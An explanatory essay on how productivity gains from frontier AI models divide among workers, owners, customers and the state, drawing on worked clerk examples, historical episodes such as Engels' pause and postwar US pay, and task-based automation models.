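# Do the productivity gains from frontier AI reach ordinary workers?

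## What would it mean for AI gains to reach ordinary workers?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Office workers, programmers, lawyers and others use them to draft text, write code, search documents and answer customers, often faster than they could without help. Economists measure this improvement as productivity, or output per hour of work. Higher productivity makes more income available per hour worked, but it does not determine who gets it. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, the possible outcomes are higher wages, lower prices, shorter working time, bigger profits or fewer jobs, and which of them happens depends on factors such as competition, ownership, taxes and workers' bargaining power.

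"Ordinary workers" here means people who live mainly on their pay rather than on what they own. Some of the gain might reach them directly from the model. The rest has to reach them through someone else, and critics have long mocked the hope that it will as "trickle-down".

A hypothetical clerk can illustrate the possibilities. She earns $30 an hour and works 40 hours a week, so her weekly pay is $1,200. An AI model cuts the time her work takes by 3 percent, which saves 1.2 hours a week. At her wage, that time is worth $36.

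The 3 percent is realistic, and perhaps low. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found average time savings of that size among Danish workers, including office clerks. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), American users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, which would put the clerk's saving at about $65. The same economists' quarterly tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, counts non-users as saving nothing and shows 2.2 percent of all US work hours saved in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. All of these figures rest on people's own guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and the Danish one predates the current models.

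The $36 is also a valuation, based on what the employer pays for 72 minutes of the clerk's time. The gain is more than $36 if she spends that time on work worth more than her wage, and less if she spends it on busywork.

### Where the $36 can go

Suppose the clerk tells nobody, does the same work in 38.8 hours and spends the other 72 minutes on longer breaks. She keeps the whole gain as free time, as long as she is still paid for 40 hours. If she is paid by the hour and clocks out early, she gives up $36 in wages for 72 minutes at home, and her employer gets the same work for $1,164.

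Surveys in two countries disagree on whether workers take the time AI saves them as leisure. In Denmark, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) reports that 85 percent of chatbot users moved saved time to other job tasks, while fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. In South Korea, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers and found that recent users had cut their working time by 3.8 percent. Those who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers take the gain mainly as leisure on the job, which seems too strong. The share of users' time at work that went to leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, well short of the whole saving, and noisy answers to either survey question would also push the correlation toward zero.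 Danish workers, meanwhile, may be reluctant to report taking longer breaks.

The $36 can also become pay if the employer raises the clerk's wage by 90 cents, to $30.90. Economists use *pass-through* to mean the fraction of a productivity gain that shows up in the pay of the workers concerned, so a 90-cent raise is full pass-through and a 30-cent raise is one third. The employer here is an intermediary, meaning a party or market that stands between the model and the worker and determines how much she gets. An employer has little reason to give her the raise unless she could leave or bargain, and AI may weaken her bargaining position. Quartz describes a junior associate at a law firm who bills more hours with AI on an unchanged salary. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told the magazine that an associate who could once demand 20 percent of billable hours now settles for 10, because the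 firm can turn to AI if she asks for more. His example illustrates the logic and is not a measurement. The Danish researchers measured pay and found no detectable effect of chatbot use through 2024.

If rival firms have the same tools, competition may force the employer to cut prices, and then customers get the $36. The clerk benefits as a customer to the extent that she buys what clerks like her help produce. A firm with market power doesn't have to cut its prices.

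The owners may instead keep the gain. The employer might get 3 percent more work out of the clerk for the same wage, or might employ fewer clerks. In an office of 34 clerks, saving 1.2 hours each per week frees 40.8 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. The employer can then drop one clerk and cut payroll by $1,200 a week. That money goes to the owners, while the other 33 clerks earn what they did before. Some of the money may go on to the owners of other companies, because the employer has to pay a software vendor, which in turn pays the model's developer. A clerk whose pension fund holds shares in any of these companies gets a small part back.

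The state takes a share of most of these gains by taxing wages, profits and sales. It can return the money as services, lower taxes or cash. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines such options, including support for laid-off workers and changes to the taxation and ownership of capital.

The $36 can go to several places at once. The employer might give a raise of 20 cents an hour ($8 a week), pay the vendor $6, cut prices by $10 and book the remaining $12 as profit, of which a 25 percent tax would take $3. Pass-through would then be 22 percent ($8 of $36).

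### What "without intermediaries" would require

On the direct route, a worker uses the model herself and keeps the resulting time or money, without relying on anyone else to pass it on. Taken strictly, this is hard to satisfy. She must be able to get the model on her own and be free to use it for her work. She must also either decide how to use the time she saves or sell the output herself, and nobody can respond by raising her targets or lowering the price she gets.

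Employees can rarely get money this way, because the employer sets the wage, but they can directly take time or an easier day. A self-employed bookkeeper is better placed to get money. If she charges a client $1,200 for a job that used to take 40 hours, and a model saves her 72 minutes, she can keep that time for herself or sell it to another client for $36. She keeps this gain until other bookkeepers with the same model offer to do the job for $1,164.

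Many workers start using chatbots on their own. Humlum and Vestergaard found that among Danish workers whose employers neither encouraged chatbots, provided them, nor offered training, 41 percent had used one at work at least once, though only 7 percent used one daily. Where employers did all three, the figures were 93 and 28 percent. So workers' use of chatbots depends partly on their employers, even before the question of how to divide the gains arises.

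The developer is also an intermediary. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, argues that the few companies that control the infrastructure behind AI can influence the terms on which everyone else gets access. For a worker who buys her own subscription, one of those terms is the price. At $20 a month, it takes about $4.60 of her $36 each week. Marciniak also notes that falling running costs and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push the other way. These reduce dependence on the companies but don't end it, because someone still has to train the models and supply the chips. So in practice, "without intermediaries" can only mean that once a worker has access to a model, nobody else decides how much of the gain she keeps.

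### Pay, output and the labor share

Statisticians use a few broad quantities to track how a whole economy divides the gain. Productivity is output divided by the hours worked by everyone, including the self-employed. In US nonfarm businesses, it rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The real wage is pay adjusted for changes in prices. Pay is best measured with benefits included, since an employer can reduce it by cutting benefits. Capital is the equipment, buildings, software and computing power used in production, and by extension the people who own them. The labor share is the fraction of income from production that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the rest goes to capital.

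An identity ties these together. If an average hour of work yields $50 of output and workers receive 60 percent of it, the average wage is $30. In general:

> real wage = productivity × labor share

> growth in real wage = growth in productivity + growth in labor share

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the growth version throughout its model of AI and the economy. This version holds exactly when growth is measured in logarithms and very nearly for small percentages. Any two of its terms determine the third.

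Now let AI raise productivity by 3 percent.

| | Output per hour | Labor share | Real wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50.00 | 60% | $30.00 | |
| Share falls, wage rises | $51.50 | 59% | $30.39 | +1.3% |
| Share falls, wage falls | $51.50 | 58% | $29.87 | −0.4% |

A drop in the share from 60 to 59 percent is one percentage point, but the calculation uses the relative decline, which is 1.7 percent. Workers in the middle row get a smaller share of a larger total, and their average wage still rises. If the share drops below about 58.3 percent, the average wage falls even though each hour of work produces more.

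Something like the bottom row happened recently in the United States. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, nonfarm productivity rose 2.2 percent while real hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The labor share in the same series fell to a record low. These figures are not evidence about AI, because investment, management, workforce skills and the business cycle all move productivity, and a burst of inflation can depress real pay within months.

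The identity is exact only if wages and output are adjusted with the same price index, but official figures adjust pay by consumer prices and output by the prices businesses charge. *Understanding the labor productivity and compensation gap* (Brill, Holman and colleagues, 2017) splits the gap between productivity and pay in 183 US industries into the part due to the falling labor share and the part due to this mismatch between price indexes. Each had a median effect of 0.6 percent a year from 1987 to 2015. Consumer prices are the right ones for measuring a worker's living standard, but they can mislead about whether owners are taking a larger share.

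This is also only an accounting identity, so it cannot explain why the labor share moves. Its wage is an average over people who have work, which leaves out the thirty-fourth clerk once she loses her job.

### Three questions that sound like one

Gains "reaching workers" can mean that pay rises at all, that it rises as fast as output, or that low-paid workers gain on high-paid ones. A single set of figures can support different answers. The Harvard economists Stansbury and Summers calculate that between 1973 and 2016, the compensation of the median American worker (the one in the middle of the pay scale) grew by 11 percent after inflation, while productivity grew by 75 percent. It is therefore correct to say both that the median worker gained and that pay lagged far behind productivity.

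Most of the long-run gap between productivity and median compensation comes from growing inequality among workers, not from income shifting to owners. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, finds that the gap widened by 0.99 percentage points a year. It attributes 0.61 points of that to inequality among workers, 0.19 to labor's falling share of income, and 0.19 to the divergence between consumer and output prices. Average pay can therefore nearly keep up with output while the typical worker's pay falls far behind, a difference the wage identity doesn't show because it uses averages.

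AI could make the answers differ even more. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent higher than it would have been without AI, yet the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in all other jobs 34 percent higher. The scenario is not a forecast, and they attach no probability to it. But if it came true, the higher average wage would not mean that the gains had reached the clerk, who does office work. A narrower pay gap is not good news by itself either, since the gap can narrow just because people at the top earn less.

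### How researchers look for the gain

Few datasets record both who uses AI and what they earn, so many studies rely on AI *exposure*, a score for how much of a job's work AI could do or is being used for. One common score rates each task in an occupation by whether a language model could help with it, alone or with additional software. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that this score does not record whether workers complete tasks with AI. A clerk in a highly exposed job may never have used a chatbot. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations between that score and actual use of Anthropic's Claude models, so the two are related, but far from perfectly. Yin and Ogut (2026) show in *Who Uses AI?* that scores built from usage logs are also flawed, because they partly reflect which occupations a given platform's customers come from.

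*Automation* means AI does a task in place of a worker, while *augmentation* means AI makes the worker more productive at it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52 percent of conversations on its Claude website as augmented and 45 percent as automated. These labels describe conversations, not jobs, so a clerk who hands off every translation still has a job if translation was a small part of it.

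To move from correlation toward cause, many studies use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose hourly pay rises from $30.00 to $31.50 for clerks who adopt AI and from $29.00 to $30.20 for those who don't. Adopters gained $1.50 and the others $1.20, so the estimated effect of AI is 30 cents. This estimate relies on the assumption that both groups would have had the same raise without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard test that assumption by checking whether adopters' pay was already on a different path before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The method also misses any effect that users and non-users share, and checking earlier pay doesn't fix this. If AI lowered all clerks' pay equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

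## Did earlier gains at the top reach workers?

Critics use "trickle-down" for the belief that whatever enriches people at the top will eventually enrich everyone else. The American humorist Will Rogers used the phrase mockingly in 1932, writing that Washington had handed out money at the top in the hope that it would trickle down to the needy. Hardly anyone has claimed the label since. People who favor low taxes on high incomes talk about incentives and investment instead, and the economist Thomas Sowell has argued that no school of economists ever held a trickle-down theory. The idea was more respectable in development economics. Ray, in *Uneven Growth*, links it to the assumption that all sectors of a country's economy grow at about the same pace, and notes that it strongly influenced development policy.

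In *A Theory of Trickle-Down Growth and Development*, Aghion and Bolton (1997) propose a mechanism for trickle-down growth. In their model, poor people get ahead by borrowing from the rich to start small ventures. A borrower without wealth has little to lose if the venture fails and must hand over much of the proceeds if it succeeds, so she has less reason to work hard. Lenders know this, so they charge her more or turn her away. As the rich accumulate wealth, they have more to lend, interest rates fall, and borrowing becomes easier.

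Suppose a borrower needs $100 for a venture that has a 50 percent chance of success and pays $250 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A lender who can earn 10 percent elsewhere needs $110 back on average, so he asks for $220 after a success, which leaves her $30. If plentiful savings push the return elsewhere down to 2 percent, he asks for $204 and she keeps $46. If this gives her enough reason to work harder that her odds of success rise to 60 percent, competing lenders can accept $170.

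This works only if the savings of the rich become loans to the poor, rather than going into foreign assets or companies that would have found money anyway. It also takes time. In *A Theory of Trickle-Down Growth and Development with Debt-Overhang* (Aghion and Bolton, 1993), an earlier version of the model, inequality rises in the early phases of growth and falls only later. Even in the 1997 version, the government can speed up the process by moving wealth from rich lenders to poor borrowers. The gains also come through credit rather than wages. The clerk in the earlier example would benefit if she wanted to open her own bookkeeping business and lacked the money, but the mechanism would not raise her pay as an employee.

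### Tax cuts for the rich

In politics, trickle-down usually means cutting taxes on high incomes and wealth. LSE's *Tax cuts for the wealthy only benefit the rich* describes, for general readers, David Hope and Julian Limberg's study of what happened after such cuts in 18 rich countries between 1965 and 2015. Hope and Limberg combined seven indicators of taxes on top incomes, capital and assets into one index, and counted a major tax cut whenever the index fell by at least two standard deviations in a year. They found 30 such cuts, including Ronald Reagan's two reforms in the 1980s. Using a form of difference-in-differences, they compared each country that cut taxes with countries that had similar histories over the previous five years but made no major cut that year.

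Hope and Limberg found that five years after a major tax cut for the rich, the richest 1 percent's share of national income before tax was more than 0.7 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. They found no significant effect on output per person or unemployment. The comparison is more credible because countries that made such cuts and countries that didn't had followed similar trends beforehand. Hope and Limberg suspect that lower taxes encouraged top earners to bargain harder for pay, at the expense of people below them. But five years may be too short for some investments to pay off, and the results don't rule out a small effect on output or unemployment.

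The study is good evidence against the claim that such cuts bring growth, but tax cuts are an imperfect analogy for AI. A tax cut lets the rich keep more of the income they already have, and output rises only if they respond by working or investing more. Hope and Limberg found no such rise, so there was no extra output to share. A technology that makes an hour of work more productive raises output directly, and workers may use it themselves. How people will divide the extra output is uncertain, and the Industrial Revolution is a closer precedent for that question.

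### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him. By the estimates Allen used, British output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose only 12 percent. From 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions began to affect the whole economy, real wages did not grow. Between 1840 and 1900, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

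Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. New techniques let each worker produce more, but they required more machinery, buildings and city housing. Employers could not easily substitute labor for capital or capital for labor. Allen estimates the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2, meaning that if wages rose 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2 percent more capital per worker. Owners of scarce capital could therefore charge a lot for it, and the profit rate rose from near 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth.

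Those profits also ended the pause. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so the shift of income toward profits raised investment from about 6 percent of output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise along with output. Allen fitted his model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it also reproduces the timing of the turn between those dates, which counts in its favor. In a simulation without population growth, the pause disappears, because the country no longer has to equip so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause.

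Other historians dispute these figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's sources imply output per worker rose 39 percent, not 46, and that Allen's wage index implies wages rose 18 percent, not 12. Crafts then repeats the comparison from 1770 using newer output data. The last two rows below give his figures.

| Estimate | Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
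|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before the turn | 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| Original, after the turn | 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Revised, wages adjusted by consumer prices | 1770–1840 | +43.9% | +27.1% |
| Revised, wages adjusted by output prices | 1770–1840 | +43.9% | +39.8% |

The two revised rows differ because of the same price-index mismatch that complicates modern American figures. British factories made cotton cloth and other exports much cheaper, but workers also bought other things, whose prices did not fall as fast. Foreign buyers of cheap cloth probably got part of the gain. The labor share should be measured with output prices, and on that basis Crafts finds little lasting change, with a share of 61 percent in 1770, 56 percent in 1800 and 59 percent in 1840. Profits took a much larger share by 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. In the historian Gregory Clark's more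 optimistic series, real wages rose 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, faster than output per worker. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer that series, and Allen rejects Clark's price index, adding that even Clark's data show a pause.

Workers' living standards lagged behind output on the wage series that both Allen and Crafts use, but it is much less certain that factory owners took the difference. Crafts thinks the main problem was that there was so little to share. Steam power added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly 100 years after James Watt's patent. If AI raises output quickly, early industrial Britain is a weaker precedent than it first appears.

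National averages also don't show what happened to particular trades, and a trade that gains from mechanization at first can lose from it later. When machines began to spin yarn, the weekly pay of the handloom weavers who turned it into cloth rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then the power loom arrived, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

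### The United States from 1947 to 1973

American workers shared in the rapid growth after the Second World War without a comparable wait. The Economic Policy Institute estimates that productivity rose about 97 percent between 1948 and 1973, and that the hourly compensation of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up most of the private workforce, rose about 91 percent.

The gains also reached people with little schooling. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) tracks the weekly pay of full-time workers, holding the mix of sex, education and experience constant. Between 1963 and 1971, real pay rose by about 19 percent on average and by 17 percent for people who had not finished high school. (These are logarithmic changes, which are close to percentages when small.) Over the next eight years, average real pay fell by almost 3 percent. *The race between education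 and technology*, a history of US pay gaps from 1890 to 2005, describes the postwar years as part of a longer decline in educated workers' pay advantage, which lasted until about 1980. By 2005, the college pay advantage had returned to its 1915 level.

Unions may have contributed a lot to the postwar pattern. The supply of educated workers is another possible explanation, which economists have studied with a simple model.

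### Skill-biased technical change

Suppose the economy uses two kinds of labor, college workers (C) and high school workers (H), and technology makes each kind productive to a degree a or b. A standard way to combine them is:

> output = [(a × C)^ρ + (b × H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. The usual measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If employers compete for workers, each group earns what one more worker of that kind would add to output. Dividing the college wage by the high school wage gives the skill premium:

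> college wage / high school wage = (a/b)^ρ × (C/H)^(ρ − 1)

Taking logarithms and writing D for (σ − 1) × log(a/b) turns this into the formula that Katz and Murphy estimated:

> log(college wage / high school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − log(C/H)]

The premium rises when demand for college workers (D) grows faster than their relative supply (C/H), and falls when supply grows faster. Skill-biased technical change is technical change that increases D. Technology that improves college workers' productivity more than other workers' increases D when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, it reduces D, because employers then need more high school workers to go with the more productive graduates.

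Katz and Murphy could observe wages and supply but not D, so they assumed that D grew at a steady rate. Their best fit for 1963 to 1987 was:

> log premium = −0.709 × log(C/H) + 0.033 × years + constant

The first coefficient implies a σ of about 1.41 (1/0.709). The relative supply of college workers grew by about 4.5 percent a year on average, which pushed the premium down by 3.2 percent a year, while demand pushed it up by 3.3 percent, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If supply growth slows to 2.5 percent, it lowers the premium by only 1.8 percent a year, and the premium grows by about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, if a college worker earns $30 an hour and a high school worker earns $20, after ten years the college worker would earn about $35 for every $20 the high school worker earns. If supply growth speeds up to 6 percent instead, the premium shrinks by almost 1 percent a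 year. Both cases have roughly occurred: in the 1970s graduates were plentiful and the premium fell, and in the 1980s growth in their supply slowed and the premium rose sharply.

The model fits the data only moderately well, and Katz and Murphy were wary of estimating σ from 25 yearly observations that are not independent. The steady growth in demand is also an inference from what supply does not explain. They attribute much of this growth to technology because most of the shift toward educated workers happened within industries and the effects of trade were small.

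In this model, making college graduates more productive widens the pay gap but also raises the high school wage, because more productive graduates make other workers more useful. Both groups did gain from 1963 to 1971, but from 1979 to 1987 college workers' real pay rose by about 8 percent while high school graduates' fell by 4 percent, and that of young men with only a high school diploma fell by almost 20 percent. In the model, a technology that only helps skilled workers cannot cause other workers' pay to fall, so something else must have reduced the demand for those workers or their bargaining power.

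### Routine tasks

In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that technology could replace workers as well as help them, depending on the tasks they did rather than their schooling. A computer of that era could do a task only if a programmer could write down the rules for it. Programmers could do this for bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly, so as computing became cheaper, employers bought more of it and hired fewer people for such work. Managers, engineers and others whose work called for judgment or persuasion became more productive because they could now get calculations and records cheaply. Cleaning a room or driving a truck took little schooling, but nobody could write the rules for it, so computers had little effect on that work.

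"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" used descriptions of what workers in each occupation did and found that routine work shrank most in the industries that computerized fastest. It estimated that these changes in tasks could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. The distinction between routine and other tasks also explains why a clerk with a decent wage could be more vulnerable than a cleaner with a low one, which a single scale from unskilled to skilled cannot do. The distinction is less useful for frontier AI models, which write and summarize without anyone having spelled out the rules. Current economic models of automation therefore still analyze work as tasks but divide those tasks differently.

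### Computer users and pencil users

If computers were raising the demand for some workers, the people who used them may have been earning more for it. Krueger (1991, final version 1993) tested this in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, using US surveys of more than 13,000 workers in each of 1984 and 1989. In 1989, people who used a computer at work earned 38 percent more per hour than people who did not. Much of the gap came from other differences between the two groups. It fell to 21 percent when Krueger accounted for education, experience, sex, union status and other characteristics, to 14 percent when he also accounted for detailed occupation, and to 11 percent within similar industries.

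Krueger knew that employers might be giving computers to their best people, but he argued that this could not be the main reason computer users earned more. The share of workers using computers rose from 25 to 37 percent in five years. If the best workers got them first, the pay premium for computer users should have fallen as others joined them, but it rose slightly. He tentatively concluded that computer use itself raised pay by 10 to 15 percent, and that its spread accounted for a third to a half of the increase in the financial return to education. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) later estimated from industry data that computers might explain 30 to 50 percent of the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970.

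John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke answered the premium argument in 1997 with German surveys that asked about many tools. They found a computer premium much like the American one, but also large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils at work, and for people who worked sitting down. Employers were not paying extra for the ability to use a pencil, which was not a scarce skill. Pencil users earned more because they had office jobs and the abilities that had got them there, and the usual statistical controls did not remove those differences. The same could be true of computer users.

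The pencil result shows that this kind of comparison cannot measure how much computers affected pay, though they may still have had an effect. *Computers and the Wage Structure* supports the skeptics with other data, finding that the measured returns to computer use are too high. It also raises a problem of timing, since most of the growth in US inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, when, by Krueger's figures, only about a quarter of workers used a computer on the job.

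A pay premium among AI users is suspect for the same reason. Suppose a survey finds that clerks who use AI earn $36 an hour and clerks who don't earn $30, a premium of 20 percent. If the same two groups earned $34.00 and $28.50 before chatbots existed, the premium was already 19 percent, and AI probably explains very little of it. A researcher could also apply the pencil test by checking whether people who make video calls at work earn a similar premium. Before-and-after comparisons like Humlum and Vestergaard's avoid counting such older differences as effects of AI.

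### Has American pay separated from productivity?

The Conversable Economist blog post *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) likens recent decades in America to early industrial Britain, when technology advanced and profits soared but typical wages stagnated. Economists mostly agree that the median worker's pay has fallen far behind productivity since 1973, but they disagree about whether productivity growth still raises pay.

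The Economic Policy Institute argues that growth alone no longer benefits typical workers, and blames policies that weakened unions, let inflation erode the minimum wage and tolerated high unemployment. On this view, a productivity boom from AI would mostly repeat the pattern of the last fifty years unless workers regained bargaining power.

Stansbury and Summers point out that pay can respond fully to productivity and still lag behind it if something else lowers pay at the same time. They tested whether pay grew faster when productivity grew faster, smoothing the figures over several years and adjusting for unemployment. Between 1973 and 2016, one additional percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 point of additional growth in median compensation. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7.

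Their estimates imply that the opposing force was large. Productivity grew by 75 percent over those 43 years, or about 1.3 percent a year, which should have added 0.9 to 1.3 points a year to median pay. Median pay actually grew by about 0.2 percent a year, so other forces must have subtracted roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points. Stansbury and Summers doubt that technology alone was responsible. If it had been, pay should have fallen behind fastest when productivity grew fastest, and they found little sign of that.

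This conflicts less with the Economic Policy Institute's position than it seems to, since weaker unions and a lower minimum wage could hold pay down while productivity pushes it up. The two sides disagree about what faster productivity growth would do if nothing else changed. Stansbury and Summers have the better evidence on this, and it suggests that typical pay would rise. But their evidence comes from one country and a few swings in productivity growth, in decades when people still did most of the work despite new technology.

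## When does a productivity gain raise wages in theory?

Economists now usually study automation with models that divide work into tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane assumed that computers would take over only routine tasks. In newer models, machines can take over any task they can do more cheaply than a person, so AI could take over drafting letters as well as filing them. These models can also explain how a technology can make a country richer but some of its workers poorer, which the simple model of skill-biased technical change could not.

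### Who does each task

Suppose the clerk's office enters 10,000 invoices a month. A clerk who earns $30 an hour enters 20 invoices an hour, so each one costs $1.50. If software could do it for $2.00, the employer would leave the work with the clerks. In general, competing firms give each task to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper:

> cost of a task = the smaller of (wage / output per hour of labor) and (rental cost / output per unit of capital)

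The rental cost is what a firm pays to use a unit of capital for a year, whether it leases servers or ties up its own money in them.

Now a better AI model cuts the software's cost to $1.20 an invoice, and the employer switches the invoices to the software. The clerks lose 500 hours of work a month, worth $15,000 in pay, a loss economists call displacement. The office saves 30 cents an invoice, or $3,000 a month. Whoever gets that money spends or invests it, which raises demand for work that people still do, perhaps in another industry. The office may also find new work for people, such as investigating invoices that look fraudulent.

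Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this last effect reinstatement. In their framework, new tasks for people always raise the labor share and the demand for labor. Automation alone can raise or lower the demand for labor, because displacement reduces it and cost savings increase it. Using industry data, they attribute the slower employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. According to Korinek and colleagues' summary of their estimates, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

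AI could also cut the cost per invoice to $1.20 by helping a clerk enter 25 invoices an hour. This kind of augmentation saves the office the same $3,000, but clerks still earn $12,000 of the original $15,000. They lose 100 hours of work unless the office has more invoices to enter.

The worst case for workers is automation that barely saves money, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. If the software costs $1.45 an invoice, the employer still switches and the clerks still lose $15,000 a month, but the office saves only $500. If the software costs 30 cents, the clerks lose the same amount, but there is $12,000 a month to spend on other things. Workers as a group may therefore do better with excellent automation than with mediocre automation.

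### Wages or the return on capital

The savings still have to reach someone. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, markets are competitive and firms make no lasting excess profits, so payments to labor and capital use up all output. A cost saving must then show up as higher wages, a higher rental cost of capital, or both. With a labor share of 60 percent:

> 0.6 × growth in wage + 0.4 × growth in rental cost ≈ cost saving as a fraction of output

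Their worked example is the middle one of three scenarios for 2030. AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, measured by the pay that goes to them. Firms use it on 40 percent of the instances of those tasks (an instance is one performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract). Each use cuts the cost of that instance by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. Multiplying the three numbers gives the saving relative to total pay:

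> 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054

Since pay is 60 percent of output, the saving is 0.6 × 0.054, or about 3.2 percent of output. This is also the rise in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labor and capital. The size of the rise doesn't depend on whether AI automates the work or augments the worker.

If the rental cost stays the same, the whole saving goes to labor, and wages are about 5.5 percent higher than they would have been without AI. But automation also increases the demand for capital, because servers now do work that people used to do, and this raises the rental cost. The size of the increase depends on the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the return on capital rises by one percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3. The rental cost then rises by 4.6 percent, which uses up 0.018 of the 0.032 saving (0.4 × 0.045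 in logs). Workers get less than half of the saving, and their wages are only 1.9 percent higher than without AI.

The 0.054 and the 0.032 are first-order approximations, which are accurate for small changes and less so for large ones. The exact rise in total factor productivity is 0.029. The 1.9 percent wage gain matches the exact solution, while the first-order formula would give about 2.4 percent. The 5.5 percent is consistent with either method.

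The full version of the model adds unemployment and wages that adjust slowly, which changes the results slightly. Korinek and colleagues ran it with four different elasticities:

| Capital supply elasticity | Average wage compared with no AI | Net return on capital | Labor share | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | 7.6% | 55.1% | +6.4% |
| 3 | +2.1% | 7.0% | 56.1% | +8.3% |
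| 6 | +3.7% | 6.8% | 56.5% | +9.1% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | 6.5% | 57.0% | +10.0% |

The AI is the same in every row, but its effect on the average wage ranges from a small loss to a sizable gain, depending on how readily investors supply more capital.

The average wage is more likely to fall with so-so automation, which cuts costs only slightly. The example assumes that three quarters of AI use is automation and that one new task appears for every four that firms automate. If each use of AI cuts costs by 0.45 log points, the first-order formula gives a break-even elasticity of about 1.3, below which the average wage falls. If each use cut costs by only 0.10 log points, the break-even elasticity would be about 8.6. At an elasticity of 3, the average wage would then be about 1.7 percent lower than without AI. Capital would take over just as many tasks and its rental cost would rise by almost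 as much, but the savings that offset these effects on wages would be much smaller.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI. The value of 3 is half of a long-run estimate from earlier research on wealth and automation, in which the economy takes decades to adjust fully, but it is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. Korinek and colleagues prefer a high value because much of the capital AI needs is computing power, which companies can finance from around the world and build in a year or two. That seems reasonable for data centers, but it is a judgment, and the size of the wage gain depends heavily on the value chosen.

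The bottom row of the table is the long-run case. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) show that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods such as machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, a condition they say the data support. They also find it unlikely that new technology would lower every worker's wage. Intuitively, if capital costs no more than before, firms can still use the old methods and pay the old wage. A new method only gives them another option, and competition for workers passes the benefit on to workers. This reasoning fails when capital is scarce, because the old methods also become more expensive to use. Allen explains Engels' pause similarly, arguing that the new techniques needed more capital than British savers could quickly supply.

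The result is about an average, and it does not specify how long the long run takes to arrive, so a clerk near retirement could easily stop working before then.

### Can a smaller labor share raise wages?

In the table, the labor share falls in every row, but the average wage falls only in the first. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) goes further and argues that in rich countries the labor share is now so high that automation which lowers it should raise wages.

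The average hourly wage equals output per hour times the labor share, which is the fraction of output paid to workers. Moving tasks from people to machines lowers the labor share, but the average wage still rises if output per hour grows enough to more than offset that fall. One theoretical result is that, in a competitive economy where doubling labor and capital doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. An economy with a lot of machinery and a high labor share may have people doing work that its machines could do better.

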